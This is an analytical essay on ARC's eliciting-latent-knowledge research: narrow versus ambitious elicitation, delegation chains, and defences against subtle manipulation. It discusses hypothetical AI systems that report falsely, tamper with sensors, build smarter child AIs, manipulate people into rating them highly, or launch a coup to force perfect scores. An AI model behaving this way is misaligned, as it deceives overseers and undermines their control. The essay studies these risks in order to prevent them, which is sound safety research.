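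Value learning requires an AI to learn what people value, whereas elicitation is a way for people to find out what the AI knows. Either can succeed without the other. A narrow value learner might know that the owner wants her diamond kept safe while its reporter falsely tells her that the diamond is on the pedestal. An honest narrow reporter could tell her where the diamond is without having learned whether she wants it back. The two problems overlap only when people ask about value, because a model can't tell people how good an outcome is by their own standards unless it has learned something about those standards.

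Christiano's argument for ambition applies fairly well here. A sufficiently clever machine could make far better long-term plans than any person, and people will eventually want to use such plans, including ones nobody would have thought of. If machines only helped correct mistakes that people can easily recognise, most of that advantage would be lost. Some of the plans would depend on how many people there should be, which creatures to care about, or technologies that nobody has foreseen. A reporter limited to clear questions might be unable to tell people why one of these plans is better than another.

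He still ended up defending the narrow approach to value learning. People already have clear goals, such as keeping effective control of their AI systems, gaining resources and better understanding what they want, and an AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these. He thought learning long-term values was much harder, because people often answer even simple questions about them inconsistently, and it was unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. But people can only be reassured by an AI that protects their control over it if they can find out whether they are in control. The defence of narrow value learning therefore seems to need at least narrow elicitation.

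The other reason to want the ambitious version is that a search over plans returns whichever plan looks best to people. Suppose the search covers a million plans, and people can judge all but ten of them correctly. If they mistakenly rate even one of those ten above all the other plans, the search will pick it.

A system that runs a hospital might look for cheap ways to keep its patients stable and find a plan that leaves them in an ambiguous condition. Doctors who agreed on the facts could still debate for years whether to call it life. A narrow reporter could describe the patients' heartbeat and breathing accurately. People who want more would like the model to report, before anyone carries out the plan, what the doctors would conclude if they had those years. Such cases presumably motivated the earlier work on ontology identification.

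People could instead reject any plan whose outcome they would dispute. That would deal with the hospital case if they noticed that the outcome was disputable. It might also exclude some of the best plans, though ARC thinks this loss would be small.

### When the predictor stops tracking the diamond

In *Is ELK enough?* (2022), Adam Shimi questions the assumption made so far that an honest reporter can at least answer the question about the diamond. The work was joint with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge). Shimi assumes that a perfect direct translator already exists and looks for plans on which it still gives the wrong answer.

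Shimi's first example is a plan that feeds every sensor the data it would have produced if the vault had done nothing. He calls this going into the matrix. Anything may happen after that, as long as the sensors never go back to showing the real room, so there are many such plans, and in some of them a thief takes the diamond. A direct translator ought to answer "yes" on some of these plans and "no" on others.

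But a predictor might do no more computation than its forecasts require. Once the plan has permanently cut off the sensors, no future footage depends on the real diamond, so the predictor can stop tracking it. It still has to forecast a diamond on the screen, which behaves exactly as the real one would have on a quiet night, so it reuses the variable it used for the real diamond. The translator reads that variable and answers "yes" on every one of these plans, wherever the real diamond is. Shimi claims only that such a predictor would be accurate and need somewhat less computation, not that it is likely, and that is enough for a worst-case argument.

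In this case it helps to ask, "Has anyone tampered with the sensors?" An honest reporter should answer "yes", because the predictor can be lazy only because it knows that the sensors will never recover.

In the second example, the plan builds a new AI, smarter than the predictor, which Shimi calls a child AI. The predictor can't predict what the child will do, but it can predict that the footage will look like that of a quiet night. Shimi compares this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where you can't predict his next move but can predict that you'll lose. A lazy predictor might then track nothing after the child appears, so it would have no variable for whether the child tampers with the sensors. The question that worked before might now get a misleading "no", and the owner would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that *could* tamper with the sensors.

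Shimi admits that in both cases some question reveals the problem. He worries that a plain question about a diamond leads to one about sensors and then to one about AI systems, and nobody knows how far the list goes. Asking whether the footage will look normal for the normal reason might cover both of his examples. The true reason is the tampering in the first case and the child AI in the second, and the predictor relies on that reason to make its forecast, which is ARC's own test. Some plan might still get round this question too.

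The main objection in the comments was that neither example breaks ARC's success condition. The predictor doesn't know where the diamond is, so it has no knowledge to withhold or use against anyone. Shimi replied that the planner, the part of the system that chooses the actions, might know what the plan is for when the predictor doesn't. The commenter had imagined a single network that shares most of its computation between predicting, planning and reporting, so that the reporter would have access to all of it. Shimi agreed that his examples wouldn't really apply to such a network, and came to describe his post as basically a hardness result for cases where nobody has access to the planner.

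How much this matters depends on what the planner is. A brute-force search tries plans and keeps the one with the best score, so it has no information about them beyond the scores. A trained planner may have learned why certain plans work, and Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote that in practice they would care about eliciting knowledge from each additional model of this kind. Shimi's examples therefore support covering every part of the system, the broadest kind of ambition in the table. They don't support the demands about borderline cases or values, because every question in the examples is clear.

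### Checking an answer that nobody could label

Even the narrow version has to deal with cases that people can't label from the footage. But a researcher can stage such a case by swapping the diamond herself and hiding the swap from the labellers. She knows the right label, so she can check the reporter's answer against it.

If an answer depends on a concept that people lack, somebody has to learn the concept before anyone can check the answer. They can then test it against what they observe. People who accept the model's account of viruses should be better than believers in miasma at predicting who will fall ill after the next party. Researchers could also test a method on concepts that some people already have. Christiano and colleagues suggest training on weaker data and evaluating the results against overseers held out of the training. That might mean training on labels from people who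 know only miasma and having doctors mark the answers. A good result would show that the method can produce correct answers about viruses from labels based on miasma. It would be weaker evidence about concepts that the doctors themselves lack.

Borderline cases and values are harder to check, because the standard is what people would conclude after reflection, and someone has to do the reflecting. A group could discuss the man with the machine brain for a month, and researchers could compare its verdict with the reporter's prediction. But a different group might reach a different verdict. If the group had consulted the model during that month, the model might also have influenced it toward the predicted verdict.

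When nobody can supply a label, people can only judge an interpretation of the model by how well it fits everything else they know. *Towards formalizing universality* gives the example of a program that uses a large table of numbers to forecast whether the stock market will go up today. Each row and column stands for an uncertain proposition, and each entry stands for the probability that its row's and column's propositions are both true. The program constrains the entries. For instance, if propositions $i$ and $j$ together imply proposition $k$, the entry for $i$ and $j$ can't be larger than the entry for $i$ and $k$. The program picks the table with the largest determinant among those that satisfy the constraints, and reads its forecast from one corner.

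Anyone can check the forecasts against the market. The other entries may also contain accurate beliefs about the world, but nothing in the program identifies the proposition that each row stands for, so an outsider has to guess. If she guesses well, the constraints turn out to be things that people already know about those propositions. The hypothesis that the world fits such tables then explains both why the constraints hold and why the forecasts are good. With a bad guess, she would need a separate explanation for each. Christiano hopes that this argument would lead a careful reasoner to trust the entries she can't check, but he calls the discussion "pretty speculative".

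ARC's 2021 report is more wary of this kind of evidence. When the dictionary from the model's variables to human concepts is enormous, a reporter can easily make up the structure that its evaluators are looking for. The evaluators then have to choose between interpretations by checking them for consistency and judging which is least likely to rely on made-up concepts. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some dishonest reporter could always pass the consistency checks, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. For a question about a diamond, people can at least check the interpretation against many ordinary nights when they know the answer, but they have no comparable cases for a question about an alien's moral status.

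## ARC's argument that the narrow version is enough

Nobody could easily check a model's answer about an alien's moral status, but ARC doesn't think anyone needs that answer yet. It advises researchers to begin with clear questions, whatever they turn out to need later. It also claims there is "a good chance" that narrow elicitation is sufficient for deploying powerful AI safely. Someone could accept the advice and reject the claim about safety, and Christiano and colleagues tell most readers to focus on the advice.

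### Why start with clear questions

The builder and the breaker make progress only when they can agree that a strategy has failed. If a thief took the diamond and the reporter denies it, the builder needs a new strategy. If the reporter gives an odd answer about the ship of Theseus, the two may end up arguing about whether the answer is wrong.

An ambitious reporter would also have to answer the clear questions. Christiano and colleagues imagine AI systems building a complicated factory in Tanzania, which might be making tiny drones that will try to kill everyone. They have met nobody who would accept people being unable to find out whether it is. If people can't get an honest answer about the drones, it hardly matters how well the same AI discusses moral philosophy.

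The advice does depend somewhat on the claim about safety, though. A method that works for clear questions might not extend to anything else, which would waste some of the effort. ARC comes close to conceding this about hidden influences on people's decisions, which its own strategies probably couldn't detect. If there is no other way to deal with them, Christiano and colleagues think researchers may want to focus on approaches that could scale to the ambitious problem. So anyone convinced that the narrow version can't be enough has some reason to look for different methods from the start. For everyone else the advice seems sound, at least while strategies are still failing on questions about diamonds.

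### What "enough" means

The claim about safety has four premises:

1. Keeping people safe is similar to guarding the diamond in the SmartVault.
2. If the world is going well, whether people are alive, healthy and happy is never a borderline question. Once it becomes one, something has already gone wrong.
3. People don't have to decide now what they ultimately want. If they are safe and have room to become wiser, they can leave the hard questions to their later selves.
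4. In the meantime, an AI can keep their options open by gaining resources and influence that they can use once they have decided.

If all four hold, people can judge an AI's plans from clear facts alone. They need to know whether everyone is safe and still able to choose. They don't need a correct answer about borderline cases or the AI's judgment of how good the distant future would be.

On ARC's argument, narrow elicitation would be all the elicitation a safe system needs, but the system would still need other parts. ARC uses a deliberately silly example to show where elicitation fits in. People score cakes baked by an AI called Cakey from 1 to 10. When Cakey becomes clever enough, it launches a coup and forces everyone to give it tens forever. To get equally good cakes without the coup, ARC would first search for instructions that let a person, with AI assistants, bake as well as Cakey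 would have. The best instructions might include a model of the world that nobody can read, so ARC would then use elicitation to connect that model to concepts such as "people" and "alive". The assisted person would score predicted futures by whether people are safe and can still decide for themselves, and ARC would train a new AI on those scores.

Christiano and colleagues think that much of the difficulty lies in the elicitation step, and that scoring requires only "very mundane and unambiguous facts". They also say that every step has potential problems. Even if all the steps went perfectly, the new AI might behave well in training and catastrophically afterwards.

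One answer in the forum thread *how is arc planning to use elk* describes the plan more simply. People would train an AI on how much they like the actions it proposes. This is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that when the AI knows more than they do, they would first use elicitation to learn what they need to know to rate an action.

Another contributor to the thread points out that if elicitation is ambitious enough to make people understand their situation correctly, a very simple procedure around it would be enough to get good outcomes. A narrow reporter leaves more to the people giving the ratings, so the claim about safety depends heavily on what they can do with clear answers.

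### People are not diamonds

The diamond comparison works well for survival. A mother can understand that her children are alive without understanding the plan that kept them alive, just as the vault's owner can understand that her diamond is on its pedestal.

But the owner wants the diamond to stay exactly as it is, whereas an AI that kept people exactly the same for fifty years would have done something terrible to them. ARC allows for this by asking that AI systems also give people space to grow up and become wiser. However, "Has she had space to become wiser?" isn't a clear question in the way that "Is she alive?" is, so the analogy supports only half of what ARC needs. The other half depends on whether people can judge their own growth through clear questions, which ARC tries to show with a chain of delegation.

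### Ambiguity as a warning sign

The premise about ambiguity matters because it could turn a weakness of the narrow version into a safeguard. People can't rely on a narrow reporter in borderline cases, but ARC responds that people whose lives are going well don't end up in them. A woman who has slept, eaten breakfast and gone to work is alive by anyone's definition. The hospital patients' ambiguous condition would be reason enough to reject that plan, even if the doctors never settled their debate.

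The premise doesn't imply that all is well whenever the answers are clear, because someone could be alive, fed and cheerful even after an advertiser has manipulated her.

ARC's argument is more convincing for some words than for others. "Alive" is almost never in doubt on an ordinary day. "Healthy" is less clear, since some deaf people reject the idea that deafness is a health problem. It can be hard to say whether someone is happy in the first month with a new baby, and usually nothing has gone wrong. If every unclear use of these words counted as a warning, warnings would be constant. ARC presumably has in mind a more radical kind of doubt that would arise only if somebody had done something very strange.

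Even a change that people welcome can raise radical doubt. Suppose a woman's brain is failing, and an AI can gradually replace the damaged tissue with artificial parts. After ten years most of her brain is artificial. Philosophers disagree about whether she is the same person, but she is delighted, because the alternative was dementia. Medicine already has a milder case. Ventilators save many lives, but they can keep the heart beating in a patient whose whole brain has stopped working, and some people still dispute whether such a patient is dead. Very few of them would want to get rid of ventilators.

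An AI that treated all such ambiguity as a disaster would withhold the brain treatment. ARC could reply that the treatment can wait, since it expects AI systems to leave most changes until people have worked out which ones are good. That delay may be small for humanity as a whole, but the woman will have lost her mind before the deliberation ends.

The warning also might not reach the people asking. ARC doesn't require correct answers in ambiguous cases, so a reporter could answer "Yes, they're alive" about the hospital patients and still meet the success condition. To discover the ambiguity, people would have to ask clear questions, such as whether the patients can speak, or whether they look well for the usual reasons. But as with the machine-made strawberry, an unusual history doesn't show whether a result is welcome, and the brain treatment would have an unusual history too. People would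 still have to look into each warning and decide whether the result is welcome.

ARC argues briefly for this premise, and the argument is good when the question is whether people have survived. ARC does not estimate how many good futures the warning would rule out.

### Passing the hard questions on

ARC's proposal for leaving decisions to later people is called indirect normativity, which means defining what is good through a process for working it out. Christiano and colleagues use it to illustrate why the narrow version may suffice. They don't claim that their definition is fully precise, or even necessarily desirable.

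Suppose the owner's AI is deciding whether to lock her front door. It can predict two versions of her tomorrow, $H_1$ if it locks the door and $H'_1$ if it doesn't. She asks clear questions about both, such as whether the woman on camera is really her, whether she is hurt, and whether she has eaten. The reporter answers that both women are really her and neither is hurt, but $H'_1$ missed a meal, perhaps because somebody walked in and emptied the fridge. She therefore prefers $H_1$. She reached this preference by comparing two possible days, without working out how a locked door will affect the next century.

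The AI considers many more than two possibilities. The owner's favourite of all the people she could delegate to becomes $H_1$, and the AI then predicts whom $H_1$ would choose if she could ask questions in the same way. That person is $H_2$, who chooses $H_3$, and this continues for a long time. Finally, the AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

The chain is a calculation the AI uses tonight to choose what to do about the door, and nobody actually hands anything over. Each judge has to evaluate only a short step, and later judges have more experience. With steps of one day, the ten-thousandth judge may have had about 27 years to think about aliens. The owner never has to form an opinion about aliens, because she defers through the chain to people who have one.

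The delegate whose decisions she most trusts will usually be herself in the near future. She could pick someone else if she were about to die or thought another person wiser, and she could even pick a machine. She doesn't have to think of every relevant question herself, because two powerful AI systems could debate which person she should choose, each justifying its predictions by asking the predictor questions through the reporter.

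The version so far assumes that the AI knows exactly what each action will lead to. Suppose instead that she has a 90% chance of eating tomorrow if it locks the door and a 60% chance if it doesn't. If she gives a day with dinner a score of 1 and a day without dinner a score of 0, locking the door gets 0.9 and leaving it unlocked gets 0.6. She is then choosing a probability distribution over delegates, $D_1$, instead of one person. In later steps the AI would choose each new distribution to suit a random member of the one before:

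$$D_{t+1} = \arg\max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_t}\,\mathbb{E}_{h' \sim D}\,[\,u_h(h')\,]$$

Here $u_h(h')$ is the score that judge $h$ gives to handing over to $h'$. This causes problems when judges use different scales. If the version of her who missed dinner gives scores up to 1,000 and the version who ate gives scores up to 1, the hungry one will dominate the decision despite being nine times less likely. Christiano and colleagues agree that adding up the judges' preferences isn't straightforward, but believe people can resolve the questions it raises.

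Two other complications seem more serious. One is that a judge may have no way to get food for the night and wish the AI had acted differently a week earlier. The AI should take account of that wish in advance, while it can still act on it, but a chain that only looks forward has no obvious way to include it.

The AI must also answer conditional questions, such as how the owner would reply next week if the AI took one action now and another later. ARC isn't sure this is reasonable to ask, but is optimistic because any agent with long-term plans must consider such possibilities at least implicitly. These questions become much harder when the AI has to predict other agents who are weighing their own options, and Christiano and colleagues find it fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem for their proposal even after someone solves narrow elicitation. If so, honest answers to clear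 questions wouldn't be enough to carry out the proposal.

### The assumptions behind the chain

Christiano and colleagues state four assumptions that they consider critical:

- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while an AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and preserve their options.
- People are content for AI systems mostly to wait until future people have worked out what is good. Until then, the systems do the basics according to current moral views, and this doesn't stop them from gaining resources or keeping people safe.
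- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can reason correctly about their situation.

For both the AI and the people, "basic" reasoning means reasoning at least as complex as that in ARC's own report.

Christiano calls the assumptions about safety and waiting "strategy stealing". Under these assumptions, if a hostile AI has a good plan for gaining lasting power, an AI working for people can follow a similar plan and save the gains until those people know what they want. They then don't have to grow wiser as fast as AI improves, because their own AI competes for them while they think.

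The first assumption implies that looking after people is a light burden for an AI, and this is the least secure part of the argument. A hostile AI doesn't have to keep anyone fed or provide breathable air. If the quickest way to build its factories poisons a river, it can poison the river, while an AI that has to look after the people downstream must find a slower way or pay for clean water. ARC doesn't argue that the burden is light, and whether it is depends on details that nobody knows yet, such as how many more resources it takes to prevent harm than to cause it.

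ARC doesn't expect any AI to predict the opinions of people in the distant future in detail. The AI only has to know that they will want to be safe and will be unhappy if they have lost control of their future. If no AI can gain influence over the distant future, people lose nothing when their own AI can't either, and it can concentrate on the near term. If a hostile AI can gain that influence, it must already reason about gathering resources for its future copies, which will gather more for later copies. This reasoning has much the same structure as the chain of delegates, so an equally clever AI on people's side should be able to follow that chain. It would also have to understand what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change.

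This argument is reasonable only for an AI that is as clever as its rivals, reasons about people with some minimum competence, and answers honestly about the futures it predicts. Solving narrow elicitation would make those answers honest, and the limits on overhead in ARC's success condition would help the AI stay as clever as its rivals.

### Small errors over many steps

The premise that people can leave hard questions to their later selves has more support than the premise about keeping their options open. Later people will have had more time to think, can change over generations, and can build any tools they like, including any other kind of AI people might have built in the first place. If they can't work out what to do, ARC thinks "there's not really any hope for a solution."

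They will get there only if the chain doesn't go wrong on the way, and small errors can accumulate. Suppose that at each daily step there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the judge picks somebody whose judgement has gone bad in a way that later judges never correct. After 30 years, or nearly 11,000 steps, the chance that the chain is still sound is about one in three. If the chance of error at each step is one in a million, the chance that the chain is still sound is about 99%. The result depends almost entirely on this error rate, which nobody can measure, and on whether later judges notice earlier mistakes. They might well notice a factual mistake, but a judge who has slowly become cruel or gullible may like successors who resemble her.

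Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk. People make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on the same process, in which each self passes its judgement to the next. ARC says the difference is that an AI also asks about people's preferences and acts on them, but people can still be as cautious about changing as before. The AI might even help, since in ordinary life people can't question tomorrow's self before deciding how to spend today.

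The comparison is less exact than ARC suggests. In ordinary life, a person has a few possible futures and ends up in one without inspecting the others. The owner in ARC's scheme picks her favourite from everyone the AI has considered, which may be an enormous number. A search that large is more likely to turn up someone who looks trustworthy and isn't. ARC calls this adverse selection in a footnote and suggests that she might do better to delegate to a distribution of people. If she spreads her choice over a thousand candidates who look about equally good, a single bad one has little influence. That wouldn't help if the same flaw made all thousand look good to her.

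She may also have flaws at the start. A commenter in *how is arc planning to use elk* worries that an AI could satisfy desires people have but would rather not have, and lock them in on a large scale. Some people, for example, want to hurt others to get ahead. Leaving decisions to later selves gives such a person time to change her mind, which is an advantage over an AI that gives her what she wants today. But she chooses the first delegate. If she would rather be the woman who ruined her rival than the woman who forgave him, she will make the wrong choice even if the reporter accurately identifies which is which.

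## Harms that clear questions do not reveal

Someone who has sound judgement when she picks her first delegate can still lose it later without ever getting a worrying answer. If she asks about herself in 24 hours' time, she can find out whether she has eaten or been shot, but not necessarily whether a persuasive acquaintance has talked her into a position she wouldn't really endorse, or has played on her feelings in a way that will change her conclusions years later. Christiano and colleagues also imagine a virus that transforms a person's long-term values but has few noticeable short-term effects.

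Clear questions do not reveal subtle manipulation, which influences people's later judgements in ways they can't recognise as harmful before or after it happens. ARC raises this problem as an objection to its own claim that narrow elicitation may be enough for safety.

### Noise and clever plans

Suppose a man can't decide between two job offers. On Monday he wakes up leaning towards one of them and puts it down to mood. A stranger's remark on Sunday may have swayed him by accident, or the company may have used a very detailed model of his mind to choose that remark and arranged for him to hear it. If he asks why his mood changed, a narrow reporter may answer "chance" in both cases, as it may about Bob's 7, because he treats whatever moves his moods as noise.

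If he asked whether the company sent the stranger, the reporter would have to answer correctly. But he would need to think of the question, and a cleverer company could use a method he has no words for. He would also learn little from hearing that somebody was trying to influence him, since recruiters, friends and advertisers do that every day.

The reporter would still reveal a future in which everyone is dead but the cameras show happy people. The remaining danger is harmful influence on people who stay alive and seem well.

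The direct remedy would be an ambitious reporter that could tell him whether anything he'd object to had shaped his decision. ARC doesn't expect its strategies to produce one, so it proposes a remedy that doesn't require the AI to answer questions about manipulation.

### One advertisement in a thousand

The remedy relies on subtle manipulation being rare unless someone tries to cause it. Chance remarks and meals may shift a person's values a little, but they are very unlikely to make them devoted to one particular cause. That usually requires someone to search through a great many possible actions for one that would do it.

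In ARC's example, a man watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, the man decides that paperclips are great and spends his time making them. He can look back and find nothing wrong with how he reached this view. If his AI judges outcomes by what he concludes after long reflection, it will count a world full of paperclips as a great success and have no reason to warn him about the advertisement.

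The remedy looks at the other advertisements he might have seen. With illustrative numbers, it goes like this:

1. The AI considers 1,000 advertisements that the man could watch tonight, each leading to a different future.
2. It works out which of these futures he prefers today. He doesn't know how advertisements interact with his values, and in every future he is safe and fed, so he is indifferent between them.
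3. It predicts what his future self in each of them would think of a world full of paperclips. One self loves the idea and the other 999 think it's pretty bad.
4. It judges the paperclip world by the average of these opinions.

Christiano and colleagues don't give a formula, but a simple version would be

$$\bar{v}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} v_s(x)$$

where $S$ is the set of futures that look equally good to him now, and $v_s(x)$ is the score, from 0 to 1, that his self in future $s$ gives to outcome $x$. If the 999 give the paperclip world 0 and the convert gives it 1, the average is 0.001. An ordinary world that every self scores at 0.7 does far better. An AI that goes by the average won't help him fill the world with paperclips, and it has a reason to keep him away from the advertisement, since that leads to an outcome with a very low score.

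The man only has to learn that he would end up doing something he probably wouldn't like, judging by all the futures he has no reason to choose between. No one has to find out how the advertisement worked, or even that there was any manipulation.

The limit on scores keeps a single convert from outweighing everyone else, but the choice of alternatives matters even more. If the AI asked which advertisement each of 1,000 equally brilliant paperclip marketers would have chosen, every one would work, and the average would be 1. The comparison only helps if it includes advertisements the marketer could have run but rejected because they wouldn't have made anyone love paperclips.

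Even then, comparing the man's future selves can't reveal an effect that all the advertisements share. If watching any of them makes him slightly greedier, all 1,000 future selves will be slightly greedier, and none will stand out. To reveal the effect, the AI would have to include futures in which he spent those ten seconds looking out of the window.

### A friend with a good argument

An influence can be rare and powerful without being bad. Suppose the man might have any of 1,000 conversations tonight, and in one of them a friend makes an excellent case that he has treated his brother unfairly. Only the future self who has that conversation apologises. The other 999 still think the brother deserved it, so the average judgement is close to theirs. The comparison gives the same result here as for the advertisement, because it measures only how rare a conclusion is, not how he reached it.

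He can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which influences he wants. Most things he could put in his mouth would make him ill, so a decent meal is also rare among his options. But he wants to eat food and sees futures in which he eats gravel as worse, so he leaves them out of the comparison. In the same way, he could decide today that he wants to hear what his friend thinks about his family. He would then leave out the futures without that conversation, and the apology would no longer look unusual.

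This works as long as he knows whom to trust. It is harder if the friend has been taking advice from an AI system that is trying to get something from both of them. People also compete to persuade one another, and it can be hard to say which attempts are helpful. If he can't say what makes one conversation helpful and another manipulative, he won't learn it from the comparison. He could listen only to people he already trusts, or think things over alone until he is wiser. People could also agree early on not to take advice from powerful AI systems. But each of these precautions would keep him from hearing some good arguments.

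So the remedy is best understood as a way to block influences that people haven't asked for. It may keep the paperclip marketer out, but people would need another method to make sure that good arguments reach them.

### One healthy atmosphere in a thousand

ARC gives its own counterexample, in which the rare future is the good one. Suppose people can reason well over the long run only if they breathe air of a certain composition and pressure. A slight change in the air causes no obvious problem at first, but their reasoning deteriorates, too slowly for an outside observer to tell that anything has gone wrong.

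Now suppose the AI considers 1,000 atmospheres. The man eventually becomes deranged in 999 of them and stays well in one. For simplicity, suppose that all his deranged selves want to burn down every library and that his healthy self is horrified by the idea. All 1,000 futures look equally good to him today, so the comparison gives them equal weight.

| What the AI varies | Outcome his future selves judge | Selves who approve | Average score | Does the average give the right answer? |
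|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advertisement he watches | A world full of paperclips | 1 of 1,000 | 0.001 | Yes, it rejects the paperclips |
| The air he breathes | A world without libraries | 999 of 1,000 | 0.999 | No, it approves of the fires |

The result isn't much better if each of the 999 goes mad in his own way. No mad idea would then have a majority, but only one self in 1,000 would hold the sane opinion, and that opinion would look as suspect as the others.

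ARC's fix is to presume that the average is right unless there is an argument that one of the situations is the most similar to the environment in which people have historically lived, and so is the most likely to turn out well. Ordinary air clearly passes this test, so the one healthy self outweighs the other 999, even if nobody knows why unusual air drives people mad. The paperclip advertisement doesn't pass, because it resembles the human past no more than the other advertisements do.

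Christiano and colleagues reject the seemingly simpler approach of favouring whatever would have happened if nobody had asked the question, because other clever agents may already have shaped that outcome. In the advertisement example, if nobody asks, the man watches the one advertisement that makes him love paperclips.

The repair requires an AI that can work out which changes to people's surroundings could derail their thinking, or that acts cautiously when it doesn't know. The AI might shield people from some changes, or agree with other AI systems to change things slowly. ARC expects fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first, since there is no intelligent opponent in this case. ARC sees this as a problem humanity will face anyway if technology changes people's surroundings quickly, not as part of alignment itself.

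That's reasonable for air, and probably for food and sleep, but it is harder to apply to social life. People could know everything about how video calls work and still disagree about whether a call is more like a conversation or more like television, so a narrow reporter doesn't have to get the answer right. Somebody also has to decide which features of the past are worth keeping. For most of history hardly anyone could read, but very few people would want an AI to treat literacy as a dangerous departure from normal conditions.

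### Judges from outside

The manipulator could also be the man's own AI. People in the future are best placed to judge whether the AI's plans to gain influence for them worked. But making money in a competitive economy is difficult, and it may be much easier for the AI to change people so that they are delighted with whatever they get.

ARC's answer is that whoever judges a future should not be someone living in it. Suppose the AI is considering two plans. In one it earns money for people honestly, and in the other it makes them easily pleased and earns very little. Here are some invented scores out of 10:

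| Future under judgement | Score from people in the honest future | Score from people in the manipulated future |
|---|---|---|
| The AI earns money honestly | 7 | 10 |
| The AI makes people easily pleased | 2 | 10 |

Manipulation wins by 10 to 7 if people score the future they live in, but the honest plan wins by 10 to 2 if they score the other future. In the second case, making people easy to please doesn't help the AI, because their generous scores go to the other plan.

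The judges would do this by asking today's AI what it predicts will happen in the other future, much as the vault's owner questions the reporter about a predicted video. They should look at how people in that future live, such as whether they eat normal food, rather than rely on what those people write about their lives, since manipulated people may write glowing reports. Christiano and colleagues describe the idea as a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning, which Everitt proposed in 2018, and think it can probably work.

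Instead of making people easily pleased, an AI could make them despise every future but their own. They would then give the honest future 0, and the manipulated one would win by 2 to 0. Using more judges would help. If the AI considered 1,000 futures and people in the other 999 judged each one, a single hostile group would lower the honest future's average only from 7 to about 6.99. But this works only if few of the judging groups are manipulated, so manipulation must still be rare.

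ARC also notes that a judge may have different preferences from anyone in the future she is judging. She may also have a personal stake in it. For example, a woman who realises that the AI made a bad decision thirty years ago, and that she would never have been born if it had chosen better, may well say that she is happy with how things turned out.

### Asking what an attacker might have done

The man's AI already has to predict the results of many of its own plans to choose among them, but it doesn't choose the marketer's advertisements. To protect him against the marketer, it also has to compare the results of actions that other people, companies and AI systems could have taken. For example, it must be able to answer "What would he think of paperclips if the marketer had chosen a different advertisement?"

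It isn't clear that narrow elicitation covers this question. Knowing everything that had happened wouldn't settle it, because the question is about the man's life after an advertisement that nobody ran. Christiano and colleagues think the AI must in some sense be reasoning about the answers, but that extracting them may take an additional step beyond elicitation. They haven't seen any other approach to alignment that needs counterfactuals for similar reasons, and they have no idea whether existing work on counterfactuals will help.

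The AI also may not have learned much about these unchosen events, because to plan well it mainly needs to predict things that are likely to happen. If the marketer is almost certain to run the advertisement that works, the other 999 futures are all very improbable, but the comparison depends on them.

The AI also has to vary the right things. Suppose two marketers both want the man to love paperclips, and each has 1,000 advertisements, one of which works. Both choose the one that works. If the AI varies only the first marketer's choice, the second marketer's advertisement still converts him in all 1,000 futures, and the average is in favour of paperclips. If it varies both choices, there are a million combinations. He is converted in only 1,999 of them, about 0.2%, and the average is against paperclips again. In real life, far more than two people would have something to sell, and many of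 them would be pushing in similar directions.

How well any of this works depends on how much the AI understands about the attacker. If it is as sophisticated as the marketer, it can predict the effects of the possible advertisements as he did. If it doesn't know he exists, it can't protect anyone from him. ARC thinks the most likely case may be in between, where the AI knows there is an attacker and roughly what he is trying to achieve, but can't work out any of the particular actions he considered. ARC hopes that the abstract reasoning the AI uses to predict the attacker's success will also let it estimate what would have happened otherwise, which Christiano and colleagues call "plausible but far from certain".

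Every step also requires honest answers about the futures being compared. If the reporter misdescribes the 999 other selves, the average is worthless. The remedy therefore still requires a solution to narrow elicitation.

ARC describes the approach as its current best guess and expects many complications in making it precise. It concludes only that the approach is plausible enough that researchers shouldn't reject a training strategy merely because it can't detect subtle manipulation. That seems fair as advice about what to work on, but it gives an AI developer much weaker grounds for believing that a system with a perfect narrow reporter would be safe to deploy.

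### Could someone always explain the harm?

Some of this effort would be unnecessary if people could always understand what was wrong with a bad plan once somebody pointed it out. *The Pointers Problem* discusses a hypothesis of this kind, "no indescribable hellworlds", which holds that for every bad proposal there is an objection that can be put into words and would convince a person to reject it. If this is true, people could use AI systems to look for objections, and a bad plan would survive only if nobody found a convincing one.

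The paperclip case seems to fit the hypothesis. Nobody can explain to the man how ten seconds of video will change his values, but "If you watch this, you'll spend your life making paperclips" is still a good objection, and he would presumably switch the video off. Comparing possible futures could supply this objection by showing him how unusual that result is.

But paperclips are an easy example because almost anyone today can see that the outcome is bad. A realistic future might contain technologies, customs and beliefs that would bewilder people today, and its inhabitants might be happy either because their lives had gone well or because someone had manipulated them. If today's judges can't tell which, they may be tempted to trust the inhabitants' opinion, which would again reward manipulation.

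ARC's chain of delegates avoids this problem for today's judges because each person judges only a short step ahead. But if a change took forty years, each year would look almost the same as the one before. Perhaps nobody in the chain would ever be able to state the objection, even if the first judge would have been appalled by the result.

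## Can clear questions be separated from unclear ones?

ARC's argument depends on people being able to ask questions with clear answers. But the same question can be clear in one situation and unclear in another. "Is the diamond in the vault?" has an obvious answer if a thief has taken the diamond, but not if the vault's AI has ground it to powder and left the powder on the pedestal, or has split it in two and kept both halves in the vault. Narrow elicitation therefore needs a boundary between situations where the question is clear and those where it isn't. Critics doubt that a reporter could find this boundary without knowing a great deal about human values, and the narrow version was supposed to leave judgments about values to people.

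### The pilot without a licence

People often have to stretch their concepts to fit something new, and how they do this depends on what they want. Flint, Shimi and Miles (2022), in *Implications of automated ontology identification*, give the example of a paragliding event where people distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots for legal and practical reasons. Whether each pilot had a licence was a plain fact. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the required licence. It wasn't hard to decide how to treat the visitor, but there was more than one sensible way to do it. Someone worried about insurance might count the visitor as unlicensed, while someone worried about crashes might not.

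This is a problem for narrow elicitation because ARC's training data would contain only factual questions, such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and not questions such as "Should we go ahead with this plan?" The reporter would learn people's concepts, and people would judge the plans by their own values. But the data would cover only how people use their concepts now. In a strange enough situation, people would revise those concepts, and their values would affect how they did so. A reporter could therefore learn every current concept perfectly and still not know how people would revise them.

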